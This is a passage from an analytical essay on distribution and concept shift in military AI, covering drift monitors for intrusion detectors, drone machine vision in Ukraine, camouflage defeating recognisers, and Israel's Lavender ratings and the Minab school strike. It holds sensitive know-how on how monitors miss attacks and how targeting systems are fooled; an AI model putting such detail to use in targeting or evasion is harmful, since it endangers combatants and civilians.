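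The operators first choose a reference sample, usually from the training data or from a period when the detector was working well. The sample should match the live traffic in routine respects, such as time of day and day of the week, or the monitor will raise false alarms every weekend. It should also contain no undetected attacks, because the monitor will treat them as normal traffic. Such a sample is difficult to obtain in practice. In Breaking Defense's *AI, Cybersecurity, & The Data Trap*, Dean Souleles, then chief technology adviser to the US Director of National Intelligence, said that defenders do not know what is normal on their networks.

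Next, the monitor measures how much the live traffic differs from the reference. RAND suggests the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two samples of one numerical feature, such as how long connections last. For each duration, the test finds the share of connections in each sample that were shorter. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 60% of the reference connections and 45% of the live ones lasted less than a second, and no other duration gives a larger gap, the statistic is 0.15.

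For categories, such as which service a connection uses, a common choice is the population stability index:

PSI = sum over categories of (live share − reference share) × ln(live share / reference share)

If three services made up 70%, 20% and 10% of the reference data and now make up 50%, 30% and 20%, the index is about 0.18. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.25 indicates a severe change.

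The operators then need a threshold. With the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, they can calculate how large a gap chance alone would produce. If traffic has not changed, two samples of 1,000 independent connections will differ by more than about 0.06 only 5% of the time. For samples of 100,000, the figure is about 0.006. Operators can easily collect samples of that size on a busy network, so the test will detect changes far too small to matter. Real connections also come in bursts, which makes chance differences larger than the formula assumes. It is therefore better to use past data to set the threshold at the size of gap that has usually accompanied a real loss of accuracy.

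Checking many features causes more false alarms. If a monitor tests 40 independent features, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%. The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps false alarms rare but makes real changes harder to detect.

When the statistic crosses the threshold, the best first step is usually to have analysts label a random sample of the new traffic, because drift does not always reduce accuracy. If a unit starts holding its meetings by video, for example, the volume of traffic will change greatly, but the detector may work as well as before. If the labels show that accuracy has fallen, the operators can stop the detector from blocking connections automatically, rely more on signatures, or retrain the detector.

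### What the inputs do not reveal

RAND found that how easy it is to detect a shift depends on the dataset. One likely reason is that attacks are rare. If one connection in a thousand is an attack, and every attacker switches to a method the detector has never seen, only 0.1% of connections will look different. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic for any feature can then move by at most 0.001, and chance produces larger gaps even between samples of 100,000. The detector could go from catching 90% of attacks to catching none without setting off the monitor, and its overall accuracy would fall by only 0.09 percentage points.

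A monitor that checks one feature at a time can also miss a change in how features are related. VentureBeat's *Five signs data drift is already undermining your security models* gives the example of traffic volume and packet size, which may normally rise and fall together. If they stop doing so, someone may be smuggling data out of the network, even though each feature could stay within its usual range. Checking the features together would catch such a change but would require more data.

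Concept shift is a more basic problem, and no amount of unlabelled data can fix it. If P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same, the new inputs have the same distribution as the old ones, so no comparison between them can reveal the change. For example, administrators may often log in to a server at night to maintain it. An attacker who steals an administrator's password and keeps to the same hours and commands can produce the same records, but the correct label is now "hostile". GAO describes an attacker with little skill who broke into several devices in February 2026 using passwords stolen in earlier incidents.

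Monitoring the detector's confidence does not reveal a pure concept shift either. A fixed model calculates its confidence from the input, so if the distribution of inputs stays the same, the confidence scores will have the same distribution as when the detector was reliable. In *When Calibrated Detectors Meet New Attacks*, Alalawi (2026) points out that people who run intrusion detectors often read these scores as probabilities without checking their calibration.

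### A bound on error in a new context

Learning theory gives a more precise account of what can be known without labels. It calls the old and new data distributions "domains". The standard result, due to the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues, is

error in new domain ≤ error in old domain + distance between domains + joint error

The first term is the model's ordinary error rate, which developers estimate with a test set from the old domain.

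The distance between the old and new inputs depends on the type of model. Any two models of that type disagree on some fraction of the old inputs and some fraction of the new ones. The distance is the largest difference between these two fractions across all such pairs. It ignores changes in the inputs that could not affect the answers of any model of that type. Developers can estimate it from unlabelled data because it concerns only disagreement between models.

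The joint error is the lowest sum of errors on the old and new domains that any single model of that type could achieve. It is small if one model could do well in both. Estimating it requires correct labels from the new domain.

The proof compares the model in use, h, with the model that has the lowest total error, h*. On the new data, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on the new data is at most their disagreement rate on the old data plus the distance. On the old data, they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these limits gives the bound.

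In the stolen-password case, suppose a detector has a 2% error rate, and a kind of session that makes up 4% of traffic changes from harmless to hostile while looking the same. The distance between the old and new traffic is zero. But any fixed model that gives these sessions one label must be wrong about them either before or after the change, so the joint error is at least 4%. If some model could get everything else right, the bound is 2% + 0% + 4% = 6%. If the detector used to classify all of those sessions correctly, its error rate will rise to 6%, even though the distance alone would suggest 2%.

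*Empirically Measuring Transfer Distance for System Design and Operation* (Cody, Adams and Beling, 2021) presents a looser version in which the last term is a constant that accounts for factors such as model complexity. This is convenient for engineers, but it makes it easy to forget that the term can grow when the labels change. A small distance is reassuring only if there is another reason to think that the same inputs should still get the same labels.

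### Reweighting, new labels and slow monitors

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tested how well different repairs work. It examined selective prediction, in which a model answers only when its answer seems reliable and otherwise abstains. An intrusion detector could, for example, block traffic when it is confident and pass doubtful cases to an analyst. Coverage is the share of cases in which the model answers, and precision is the share of those answers that are right. The researchers use labelled examples to establish a statistical guarantee that precision is at least a chosen target, such as 90%. They call this guarantee a certificate, but it is a calculation, not an authority's approval.

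These guarantees can require a lot of data even when nothing shifts. If the true error rate among the answers is 5%, a developer needs 179 answered examples for an 80% chance of establishing the 90% guarantee for one group. Separate guarantees for 50 groups, such as 50 types of attack, would need 450 examples each, or 22,500 in total. If the true error rate were 9%, close to the 10% limit, each group would need 13,407. A defender may never see that many examples of a rare attack.

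The study's data are civilian. In the experiments on shift, the model sorted requests to a virtual assistant, some of which were "out of scope", meaning that they matched nothing the assistant could do. The researchers first created a label shift by raising the share of out-of-scope requests to 30%. Without correction, precision fell to 75.3%. They then reweighted the old labelled examples to match the new mix and chose a new confidence threshold. When they based the weights on the true class shares, precision recovered to 93.5%, but the model answered only 45.5% of requests. When they estimated the weights, the model answered 68.7% of requests, but precision was 86.7%, below the target.

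Reweighting works here because a label shift doesn't change what the examples in each class look like, but reweighting leaves fewer usable examples. If 6.25% of the old sample is out of scope, as in the study's usual data, then raising that share to 30% by randomly discarding in-scope requests means discarding about 84% of them, which leaves only 21% of the sample. The new mix of requests is also harder, so the model must abstain more often to be as precise as before.

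The researchers next created a concept shift by turning some of the model's confident correct answers into errors while leaving the requests unchanged. Reweighting by the inputs could not correct for this, because each weight is an input's new frequency divided by its old one, and with the frequencies unchanged, every weight was 1. When 5% of those answers changed, new labels restored precision to 91.3%, but coverage fell to 51.7%. When 10% changed, the system could not establish the guarantee and abstained on every request, as expected, since the target allowed only 10% of answers to be wrong and the shift used up that margin.

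Priye and colleagues also ran a monitor that had correct labels for 5% of the traffic. It detected a 2.5% concept shift within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. If the probes were requests, the monitor had only about 100 labels, and the shift would have added at most two or three errors among them. The system will have acted on many wrong answers before a monitor has enough evidence to detect such a shift.

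An analyst would need to label about 540 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the error rate from 5% to 7.5%, in a single test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. At five minutes each, that would take 45 hours. Missed attacks are harder to find. If one connection in a thousand is an attack, a random sample of 540 will probably contain none, and finding 50 would take about 50,000 connections. Labelling suspicious connections instead would find more attacks for the same effort, but the results would not directly show how many the detector misses.

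The virtual assistant's exact figures do not apply to military networks, where the mix of classes and the consequences of errors are different. Reweighting would still fail under concept shift on these networks, because that failure follows from how concept shift is defined.

### Limiting the change instead of adapting to it

Labels are scarce in war, so if a learning system needs new ones to adapt, perhaps engineers should limit how much its context changes. In a paper supported by the US Navy's ship-systems command, Cody and colleagues propose that engineers design and operate the whole system to keep changes within acceptable limits, instead of building ever more adaptive learners. This requires measuring "transfer distance", which is how far apart the distributions behind two learning problems are. The measure can compare the inputs alone or, if labels are available, the relation between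 inputs and labels.

The first case is a hydraulic actuator, which uses fluid pressure to move machinery. A model could tell from sensor readings whether the actuator was healthy or damaged with 98% accuracy. After engineers took the actuator apart and rebuilt it, the model did only slightly better than guessing. Small differences in the tightness of fasteners or the position of sensors can reduce accuracy. Adapting the model with data from the rebuilt actuator brought accuracy back to almost 90%, but this required examples of failures, which are rarely available for machines in service.

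The distance between the old and new sensor data, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.22 for the healthy actuator and 0.54 for the damaged one. Crews in the field mostly have data from healthy machines, so they would badly underestimate the change. Network defenders are in a similar position, with plenty of harmless traffic and few attacks. The distance estimates also needed at least 300 to 350 samples from the rebuilt machine to stabilize.

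Cody and colleagues suggest using such measurements to improve the rebuilding procedure. If one type of fault looks very different after each rebuild, engineers could set a narrower tolerance for fastener tension or mount the sensors in exactly the same place each time. This seems a good approach because a maintenance crew can follow a stricter procedure every time, while a learning algorithm would need new examples of failure after every rebuild.

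In the second, less encouraging case, a model trained to find aircraft in overhead images of Southern California had an error rate of about 2% there and about 15% in Northern California. The average distance between two batches of images was 5.60 when both came from the south and 5.97 when one came from each region, an increase of about 7%. Cody and colleagues suggest that commanders could use the distance to make a go/no-go decision before a mission, but a commander who saw only this small increase could easily think the change harmless, even though the model made roughly seven times as many errors. Their measure of distance has no upper limit and is not in units of error, so it can't go into the bound as a number of percentage points. It would need calibrating against known losses of accuracy in many regions.

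The distance was more useful for explaining mistakes. Northern aircraft that the model missed were about twice as far from the southern aircraft as the northern ones it found. But to calculate this, the researchers had to know which images contained aircraft.

An armed force can standardise maintenance, mount sensors in the same position on every vehicle and keep a model away from regions where nobody has tested it. It can likewise restrict which programs people install on its network, separate the detector's part of the network from the rest, and warn the detector's operators before changing any software. Harmless traffic should then vary less, and unusual traffic should be easier to see. A large headquarters is best placed to do this. RAND aimed its advice mainly at such organisations, because they have the computing power and bandwidth to run AI-based security systems and update them regularly.

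Controlling a network to keep its traffic familiar also has drawbacks. If every computer runs the same software, one flaw exposes all of them. Delaying a security update for this purpose would leave a known weakness open. People also use networks differently in a crisis, when limiting what they do would do a force the most harm.

A military has much less control over the weather, the places where it must fight and the enemy's choice of targets and tools, so it may have to prepare the model for a wider range of these conditions. In *Toward World Models for Network Defense*, Molina-Markham, Potteiger and colleagues, one of them at the US National Security Agency, write that current uses of AI for network defence fail to generalise. They describe efforts to train defensive agents on a broader set of simulated networks and tasks. Developers can easily vary a network's layout in simulation, but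 they still have to choose which attacks to include.

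## Drones in Ukraine and an enemy that adapts

Drone crews in Ukraine face an enemy that deliberately changes the conditions they operate in. Many of their weapons are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers using video from an onboard camera. Jammers disrupt the radio signals that carry the video and the pilot's commands, often in the last few hundred metres of a flight. Developers on both sides have responded by putting machine vision, software that interprets camera images, on the drones.

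### What the software does after the radio link fails

CSIS's 2025 study *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* draws on dozens of interviews with manufacturers and Ukrainian officials. It describes how an attack usually proceeds. The pilot flies towards the target area, finds a target on the video and flips a switch to lock on. The onboard computer then follows the target from frame to frame and steers towards it. Portable Russian jammers cover a radius of roughly 200–300 metres around a valuable vehicle, so a drone that locks on from further away can cross the jammed zone without its pilot. One Ukrainian company's module, which includes a camera and a small computer, costs about $50–100.

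Software can follow an object that a pilot has chosen more easily than it can recognise one. A tracker compares each frame with one from a moment earlier, when the light, season and paint were the same, whereas a recogniser depends on training images that may come from another season or from before the enemy repainted its vehicles. A change of paint that ruins recognition should therefore harm tracking much less. Both tasks need a clear view. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard said reliability drops quickly when the target is only a few pixels in size.

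Some drones, such as the HX-2 made by the German company Helsing, can both propose targets and fly on autonomously once the pilot confirms one, according to DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026). The commander of an HX-2 crew near Pokrovsk told DW that the system can't tell whether a target has already been destroyed. Maven's early models had the same weakness in Ukraine.

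The operator still chooses the target. A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike. The AI Incident Database reproduces an account of one attack with the Bumblebee, a drone from a venture led by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The pilot and a colleague checked the camera image against a digital map, agreed that they had the right building and released the drone, which dived without further guidance. Once the link fails, the operator can no longer correct a mistake or call off the attack. The Tyuvik, a light Russian drone described in the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, also homes in on targets its operators have selected.

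### Hit rates and who reports them

CSIS reports that autonomous guidance raises the success rate of strikes from about 10–20% to about 70–80%. It also found that highly skilled pilots already succeed 30–50% of the time without it, so they would gain less. If the best crews get the best drones, the comparison overstates what the software adds. Success is also loosely defined, since crews expect the drone to hit a tank but not necessarily at its weakest point.

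Other figures fall in the same range. According to DroneXL (2026), a sales pamphlet for the Bumblebee claims a direct-hit rate of over 70%. The Christian Science Monitor reported a Ukrainian official's 2024 forecast that AI-operated drones could reach around 80%. The agreement between these figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because one comes from interviews, one comes from a seller and one is a prediction. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) offers more direct but narrower evidence from a Ukrainian pilot, who said that without the guidance his unit could not have hit what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 kilometres away.

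The HX-2 has a fuller public record. Helsing (2026) published its own summary of military tests. Kohanets and Frolova, in *Bundeswehr Moves on $1.04 Billion AI Drone Order After 90% Hit Rate*, relayed a figure from General Carsten Breuer, the head of the German armed forces. RazomUA's *Helsing HX-2 struck 15 of 17 targets in Lithuania* covered an exercise. ECCI's *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026), a reposted Politico article, covered German defence ministry data from the front. Draft IDF's *HX-2 Drone by Helsing Proves Successful in Ukraine* relayed what soldiers told a Ukrainian state-owned outlet.

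| Where the HX-2 flew | Hit rate | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Military tests in Germany, the UK and Kenya | Close to 100% | The maker (Helsing) |
| German tests | Above 90% | A general whose forces were buying it (Kohanets and Frolova) |
| Exercise in Lithuania | 15 of 17 (88%) | News report (RazomUA) |
| Ukrainian front, early missions | 5 of 14 (36%) | Defence ministry data (ECCI) |
| Ukrainian front, later missions | About 80% | Soldiers, through state media (Draft IDF) |

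Helsing objected that 14 missions are too few to judge by. Five hits in 14 are compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 13% to 65%, but the sample is large enough to suggest that the front was harder than the exercise. If the true rate had been the same in both, chance would produce a gap this wide less than 1% of the time. The drones may also have improved between the two.

The low score at the front reflects more than the performance of the vision software. According to the ministry's data, most failures came from technical problems, including unstable video and limits in target acquisition, rather than from Russian countermeasures. Some of the drones lacked their AI components for guidance and target acquisition altogether, according to a German military presentation obtained by Bloomberg and cited in The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders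 After Technical Issues*. But three of Bloomberg's sources blamed jamming, as Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine pauses further orders of German Helsing drones after test problems* (2026) reports. Helsing rejected several of Bloomberg's conclusions, including that the drones had a high failure rate at take-off.

Hit rates also depend on which drones are counted. If 80% of drones launch properly, 60% of those get a clear view of a target, and 90% of those hit it, the maker could truthfully advertise a 90% hit rate, but the unit launching the drones would see only 43% of them hit a target. RazomUA repeats a claim that only 25% of the HX-2s in one set of trials could take off. That can't describe the same launches as the 36% hit rate, because at most 25% of those drones could have hit a target.

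DW's reporter saw the weather disrupt a mission. The crew had picked a clear day, but the motor failed at first, then clouds moved in and the pilot had so much trouble navigating that they aborted the flight. On the next mission, in better weather, they hit a truck. The unit's senior sergeant said that Helsing's earlier drone, the HF-1, had also performed badly until the company acted on feedback, and that it had since hit more than 50% of its targets around Pokrovsk. That figure is useful because it comes from a user and refers to a specific place, but if a crew flies mostly on clear days, its hit rate mostly measures its performance in clear weather.

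### Natural change and deliberate change

Some changes at the front affect drones' sensors rather than their software. CSIS lists fog, rain, snow and darkness among the conditions that weaken ordinary cameras and infrared sensors. In *Bitter cold complicates Ukraine's drone defence* (Wojazer and Vermaak, 2026), a Ukrainian soldier describes a camera that froze mid-flight and ruined an attempt to intercept a Russian attack.

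Other changes are responses to the drones. In June 2026, after Ukraine stepped up its attacks on supply roads with drones such as the American-made Hornet, Russian trucks began to appear with bold black-and-white stripes. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace and AI expert at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint makes the trucks "out of distribution" for an AI classifier. He said developers would need thousands of pictures of striped trucks to retrain the classifier, and the Russians could then change the pattern. RFE/RL had already found a truck with swirls instead of stripes.

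Ukrainian crews say the paint makes no difference. In UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026), Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a drone regiment, said it would not prevent strikes. A Hornet operator told NV that the Russians should keep painting, and pointed to the unit's strike statistics. Neither gave separate hit rates for striped and plain trucks, and crews have good reason to play down a countermeasure that works. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months, according to Rozouvan's *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (2026), but that figure doesn't show how many hit their targets.

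The experts and the crews may both be right, because Humphreys was talking about the classifier and the crews about pilots and software together. Humphreys added that a human can easily see through the disguise. Stripes could reduce how many trucks the software flags without protecting a truck that a pilot has already noticed. If so, they would matter more as each operator supervises more drones and relies more on the flags. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) said the effect also depends on the quality of the sensors and algorithms, and on how the drone combines its ordinary and thermal cameras.

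Repainting is a covariate shift, so training on pictures of striped trucks should help. But if an inflatable tank looks exactly like a real one to the camera, introducing it is a concept shift, and more pictures from that camera will not help, though a second type of sensor may tell the two apart. If an army puts out one such decoy for every real tank, a recogniser that flags every tank-like object will be wrong half the time. CSIS's summary credits AI software with countering decoys, but the study also lists decoys among the most pressing problems for target recognition and says they confuse both algorithms and people.

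Jamming can also change from one week to the next. Helsing told DW that it was adapting the HX-2 to Russia's constantly changing electronic warfare measures.

### Average accuracy and worst-case accuracy

Unlike the weather, an enemy changes in response to how well a recognition system works. An army repaints its trucks because drones keep hitting them, and is more likely to keep a pattern if trucks painted that way survive. Past conditions are therefore a poor guide to future ones, and the better a system performs in common conditions, the more reason the enemy has to avoid those conditions.

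Consider two invented recognisers that look for enemy trucks in three contexts. The shares come from last month's flights.

| Context | Share last month | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual paint, open road | 70% | 95% | 80% |
| Usual paint, among trees | 20% | 85% | 80% |
| New paint | 10% | 40% | 75% |
| **Average for last month** | | **87.5%** | **79.5%** |
| **Worst context** | | **40%** | **75%** |

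Model A's average is eight points higher. If natural events such as floods push more traffic off the open road, so that the shares become 50%, 40% and 10%, Model A's average falls only to 85.5%. But if the enemy repaints most of its trucks, so that the shares become 10%, 20% and 70%, Model A's average falls to 54.5% and Model B's only to 76.5%.

If the enemy repaints every truck, Model A's accuracy falls to 40%, the lowest that any mix of these three contexts can produce. The worst-context score that Ghosal and colleagues use to judge models is therefore a better guide to performance against an opponent than the average is. Model B becomes the better choice once repainted trucks exceed about 27% of the total, if the other two contexts stay in the same proportion to each other.

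The worst case can also be too pessimistic. Paint and labour cost money, and trucks that keep to the woods deliver fewer supplies, so an army may stop well short of creating the conditions that would lower the recogniser's accuracy most. It may also not know what those conditions are. Accuracy in use will then lie between the average and the worst case.

However, an opponent can create conditions worse than any the testers included. *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability*, a paper by West, Keene and colleagues for the Australian Army, describes an exercise in which US Marines got past an AI surveillance system by somersaulting and hiding under cardboard boxes. The training data included no such behaviour. West and colleagues think the trick would not have worked the next day if engineers had retrained the system overnight. That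 is plausible, but the Marines could have tried a different trick.

Data about natural change also stay useful for longer. Pictures from last winter will help next winter, because snow returns whatever the developers do. Pictures of a paint pattern may become much less useful once the retrained model recognises the pattern, because the enemy then has a reason to stop using it. But developers can't safely discard those pictures, since the enemy could bring the pattern back if a later model no longer recognised it. The set of appearances that a model has to cover therefore tends to grow.

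### How fast the models change, and on what data

Ukrainian developers have organised their work around frequent updates. According to CSIS, they prefer small models, trained on small datasets, that run on cheap chips and are quick to retrain. Zvook is a network of microphones that identifies drones and missiles by their sound. When a new type of weapon appears, the Zvook team needs about a week to collect enough recordings, and then updates all the stations remotely. CEPA, another Washington think tank, estimates that the wider cycle of innovation at the front takes months, or sometimes weeks.

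West and colleagues describe a faster case from mid-2022. Russian forces adopted new camouflage and decoys that confused the recognition software on Ukrainian reconnaissance drones. Soldiers sent fresh images to volunteer engineers, who retrained the model and issued a patch within days. West and colleagues write that the patch restored the drones' ability to detect enemy positions, but give no accuracy figures from before or after.

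Companies train their models on footage from their own flights and from social media, and on relevant material the military filters for them from its larger collections. In January 2026 Brave1 opened its Dataroom, a secure service where approved companies can train and test models on military data. By June more than 100 companies had access, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The Dataroom includes ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets in different weather.

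Ukraine has since opened some of its data to other countries. Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day* quotes the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as offering allies "millions of annotated frames". In August 2026 Britain signed an agreement for access to a database called Avengers Labs. It may use the data to identify targets (Rozouvan, 2026, *UK considering using Ukraine's Avengers Labs data for target identification*).

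Evidence that the shared data have improved results is thin. ArmyInform's *Over 100 Ukrainian defence-tech firms use Brave1 Dataroom* (2026) states that training on real operational data improves the accuracy of target identification, but gives no figures. This is probably true in general, because recent images from the front resemble what the drones will see. However, an officer in Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press, "Our training models are not good right now." The officer said that in battlefield tests, AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots could see, even though developers had trained the models on plenty of footage of Russian tanks.

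Merlin Hipp, founder of the German company Lancelot Systems, was more optimistic. He told the same outlet that the company's model, trained on "millions" of videos, identifies Russian targets with over 80% certainty. In a demonstration, percentages appeared above each vehicle on the screen. These seem to be the model's confidence scores, which can be far from its actual accuracy, as they were in the Air Force's missile-finding program. A fair test of data sharing would compare two copies of one model, one trained with the shared data and one without, on footage recorded later.

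### The case for speed and the case for testing

Frequent updates leave less time to test each one. How much accuracy a delay costs depends on how often the enemy changes. Suppose a recogniser is right 80% of the time against the enemy's current appearance and 40% after each change, until an update arrives. Its average accuracy over the whole period is then

80% − 40 points × (days waiting for an update / days between enemy changes)

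| | Enemy changes every 30 days | Enemy changes every 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days to retrain, no further testing | 76% | 68% |
| 3 days to retrain, 4 days of testing | 71% | 52% |

Four days of testing lowered performance by about five points against the slower enemy and 16 against the faster one. This is the best argument for rapid updating, and it is strong for a drone whose pilot confirms every target. A poor update would probably waste some drones, and the crew could go back to the old version.

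The calculation leaves out the new mistakes that an update can introduce. A hurried team that retrains a model on striped trucks may lead it to classify bold stripes as a sign of a military vehicle. The model would then find more Russian trucks, but it might also flag brightly patterned civilian ones. RFE/RL notes that Ukrainian drones hunt on roads that military and civilian vehicles both use. Geert De Cubber, a robotics specialist at Belgium's military academy, similarly told RFE/RL that developers who train an algorithm on military buses would not want it to generalise to school buses.

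Some of this testing can be quick enough to do even when there is no time for test flights. A team can keep several thousand labelled images of civilian vehicles ready and run every new version on them. It can also send an update to a few drones before the rest. Neither precaution would reliably find rare errors.

West and colleagues want armies to be able to produce, check and send out an update within 24 to 72 hours. They also warn that improvised changes like those of 2022 can bypass quality checks and leave units with incompatible versions. They propose a specialist unit to test updates in a simulated copy of the system, within limits the authorities had approved in advance. This would avoid full recertification each time, whereas the US directive on autonomous weapons calls for new tests when learning changes how a weapon operates.

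They cite electronic warfare as a precedent, because air forces already update their aircraft's libraries of radar signals in or near the theatre of war. The comparison supports their case for a specialist unit but is less convincing on testing. A technician can add one radar to a library without changing the other entries, whereas retraining a neural network on one new vehicle can change its output for all the others.

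### Whether the models would suit another war

Several armed forces are acting on the assumption that lessons from Ukraine will apply elsewhere. US soldiers flew the Hornet in Lithuania and Poland in 2026, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army deploys combat-proven Hornet strike drone* (2026), and Aeronaut Media reports that another American exercise with the drone seemed to reflect a possible conflict in the South China Sea. CEPA argues that autonomous weapons must be trained in real war conditions to be credible. Combat footage contains smoke, damage, jamming and deception that would be hard to reproduce on a peacetime test range.

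However, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) warns that a model validated only in temperate Europe may do worse in tropical or East Asian settings, even if its training data included such places. The risk grows when developers keep adjusting a model until it scores well in one theatre, because each adjustment can fit it more closely to that theatre's peculiarities. Fast updating could therefore make a model better in Ukraine and worse elsewhere.

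The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, for places such as Iraq and Afghanistan where jamming was rare. The X2 used fixed radio frequencies, and in Ukraine Russian jamming cut its communications and shortened its range. Skydio's staff told CSIS that they made more than 30 visits to Ukraine while developing a successor that can resist jamming. The fault was in the radio, not a learned model, but the X2's designers, like developers of such models, had relied on an assumption about where their system would be used.

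The main evidence that a drone can cope with different surroundings is Helsing's claim of hit rates near 100% in Germany, Britain and Kenya. Those places look very different, so the result is encouraging if the tests were demanding. But the claim comes from the drone's maker, and a military test does not have to include an enemy who studies the drone and responds.

Some parts of these systems should work better in a new region than others. A tracker that follows whatever the pilot selects depends little on the region. Drones that navigate by comparing the ground with stored satellite images need new images, which an army can load in advance. The recogniser is the part most likely to become unreliable, because it was trained on Russian vehicles in Ukrainian fields. It would probably be more useful in the Baltic states, where the likely enemy drives the same vehicles through similar country,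 than in the Pacific, where the targets and background would differ. Maven's earlier training on the Philippines did not help it in Ukraine, and there is little reason to expect a move from Ukraine to the Philippines to be easier. Before relying on such a model, an ally could test it on labelled images from the new region, including civilian vehicles and boats that Ukrainian crews never see.

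## Targeting in Gaza and Iran when the meaning of the data had changed

In Gaza and Iran, the more serious risk was concept shift, in which data could look the same as before while the correct answer changed. This differs from the case of a Russian truck painted with stripes, which looks different but is still a military truck. Someone who keeps changing phone numbers may be avoiding surveillance in peacetime but may only be displaced in wartime. A building that a database lists as a naval facility may have become a school.

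### Rating people in Gaza

Most public knowledge of how Israel rated suspected fighters comes from *'Lavender'*, Yuval Abraham's (2024) investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call. Six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers described a system called Lavender. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a fighter. Early in the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. That number depended on the minimum rating the army used to classify someone as a suspect, which changed over time.

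The best-known examples of suspicious behaviour are sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and changing address often. They come from *The Human-Machine Team*, a 2021 book that proposes a system of this kind, written by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit. Nobody has published the features that Lavender actually used, or the weight it gave to each.

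The officers told Abraham that the army approved wide use of the system about two weeks into the war, after staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had marked and judged 90% of them to be affiliated with Hamas. For a sample of 300, the margin of error from chance would be only about 3.4 percentage points either way. If the 90% rate held for all 37,000 people, the system wrongly marked about 3,700 of them.

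The sample raises larger concerns than chance error. Abraham does not report what evidence the checkers used, and if they relied on the same phone data as the software, they could have repeated its mistakes. Affiliation with Hamas is also a broader category than being a fighter, because Hamas ran Gaza's government. One officer said that the training data included civil defence workers. A model trained on such labels would tend to mark more civil defence workers, even if nothing in Gaza had changed.

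Israel disputes this account. Its military told the Guardian in April 2024 that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must examine each target independently. If analysts used fresh evidence, a misleading rating would mostly have wasted their time. But Abraham's sources said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, which would mean that the army relied largely on the rating to choose whom to attack.

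### What displacement could do to a rating

The war drove about nine in ten people in Gaza from their homes, many of them several times. Displaced people change address, lose or borrow phones and buy new SIM cards, so behaviour that was once unusual among civilians could become ordinary.

An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a territory has a million adults, 30,000 of them fighters, and a simple system marks anyone who has recently changed both phone number and address.

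| | Before displacement | After displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Fighters who fit the pattern | 60%, or 18,000 | 80%, or 24,000 |
| Civilians who fit the pattern | 0.2%, or 1,940 | 10%, or 97,000 |
| Share of marked people who are fighters | 90% | 20% |

The system finds more fighters than before, but four out of five people it marks are now civilians. A real system would combine many features and could rely on those that displacement had not affected. There may be few of these, since displacement also changes where people sleep, whom they call and which message groups they join to find food or relatives.

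Unlike the intruder with a stolen password, this change would be visible in the data, because the number of marked people would rise about sixfold. But officers could easily miss it if they worked down a ranked list to a fixed number of names, because the list would stay the same length while the proportion of civilians on it grew.

One of Abraham's sources gave some evidence that the behaviour did change, saying that Palestinians change phones all the time in war and that no automatic method could reliably tell whose number was whose. No public evidence shows how much this affected Lavender's accuracy. Israel ordered the evacuation of northern Gaza on 13 October 2023, so the sample may already have included some displaced people, and engineers may have retrained the model or dropped the affected features. It is plausible that displacement made the ratings much worse, but testing this would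 require a second sample from later in the war.

An army could try to avoid the problem by rating people only on their behaviour before the displacement. It would then have to assume that the old information still described the same people. That assumption could be wrong, because a phone that belonged to a fighter in September might belong to a cousin by December. The US military similarly assumed that old information still described a building in Iran.

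### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. According to The New York Times (2026), a preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces had hit the school by mistake while attacking the Revolutionary Guard naval base beside it. Officers at Central Command, which ran the campaign, had created the target coordinates using outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

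The US government has not published an official finding. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, told Congress in May that the incident "correlated with a US strike", according to Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian deaths. Cooper did not accept responsibility, and President Trump said in June that he did not think the United States had done it. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays an October Bloomberg report that the Pentagon's investigation had been nearly finished for months, but that the Pentagon would not publish it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. Most of what follows therefore relies on anonymous officials.

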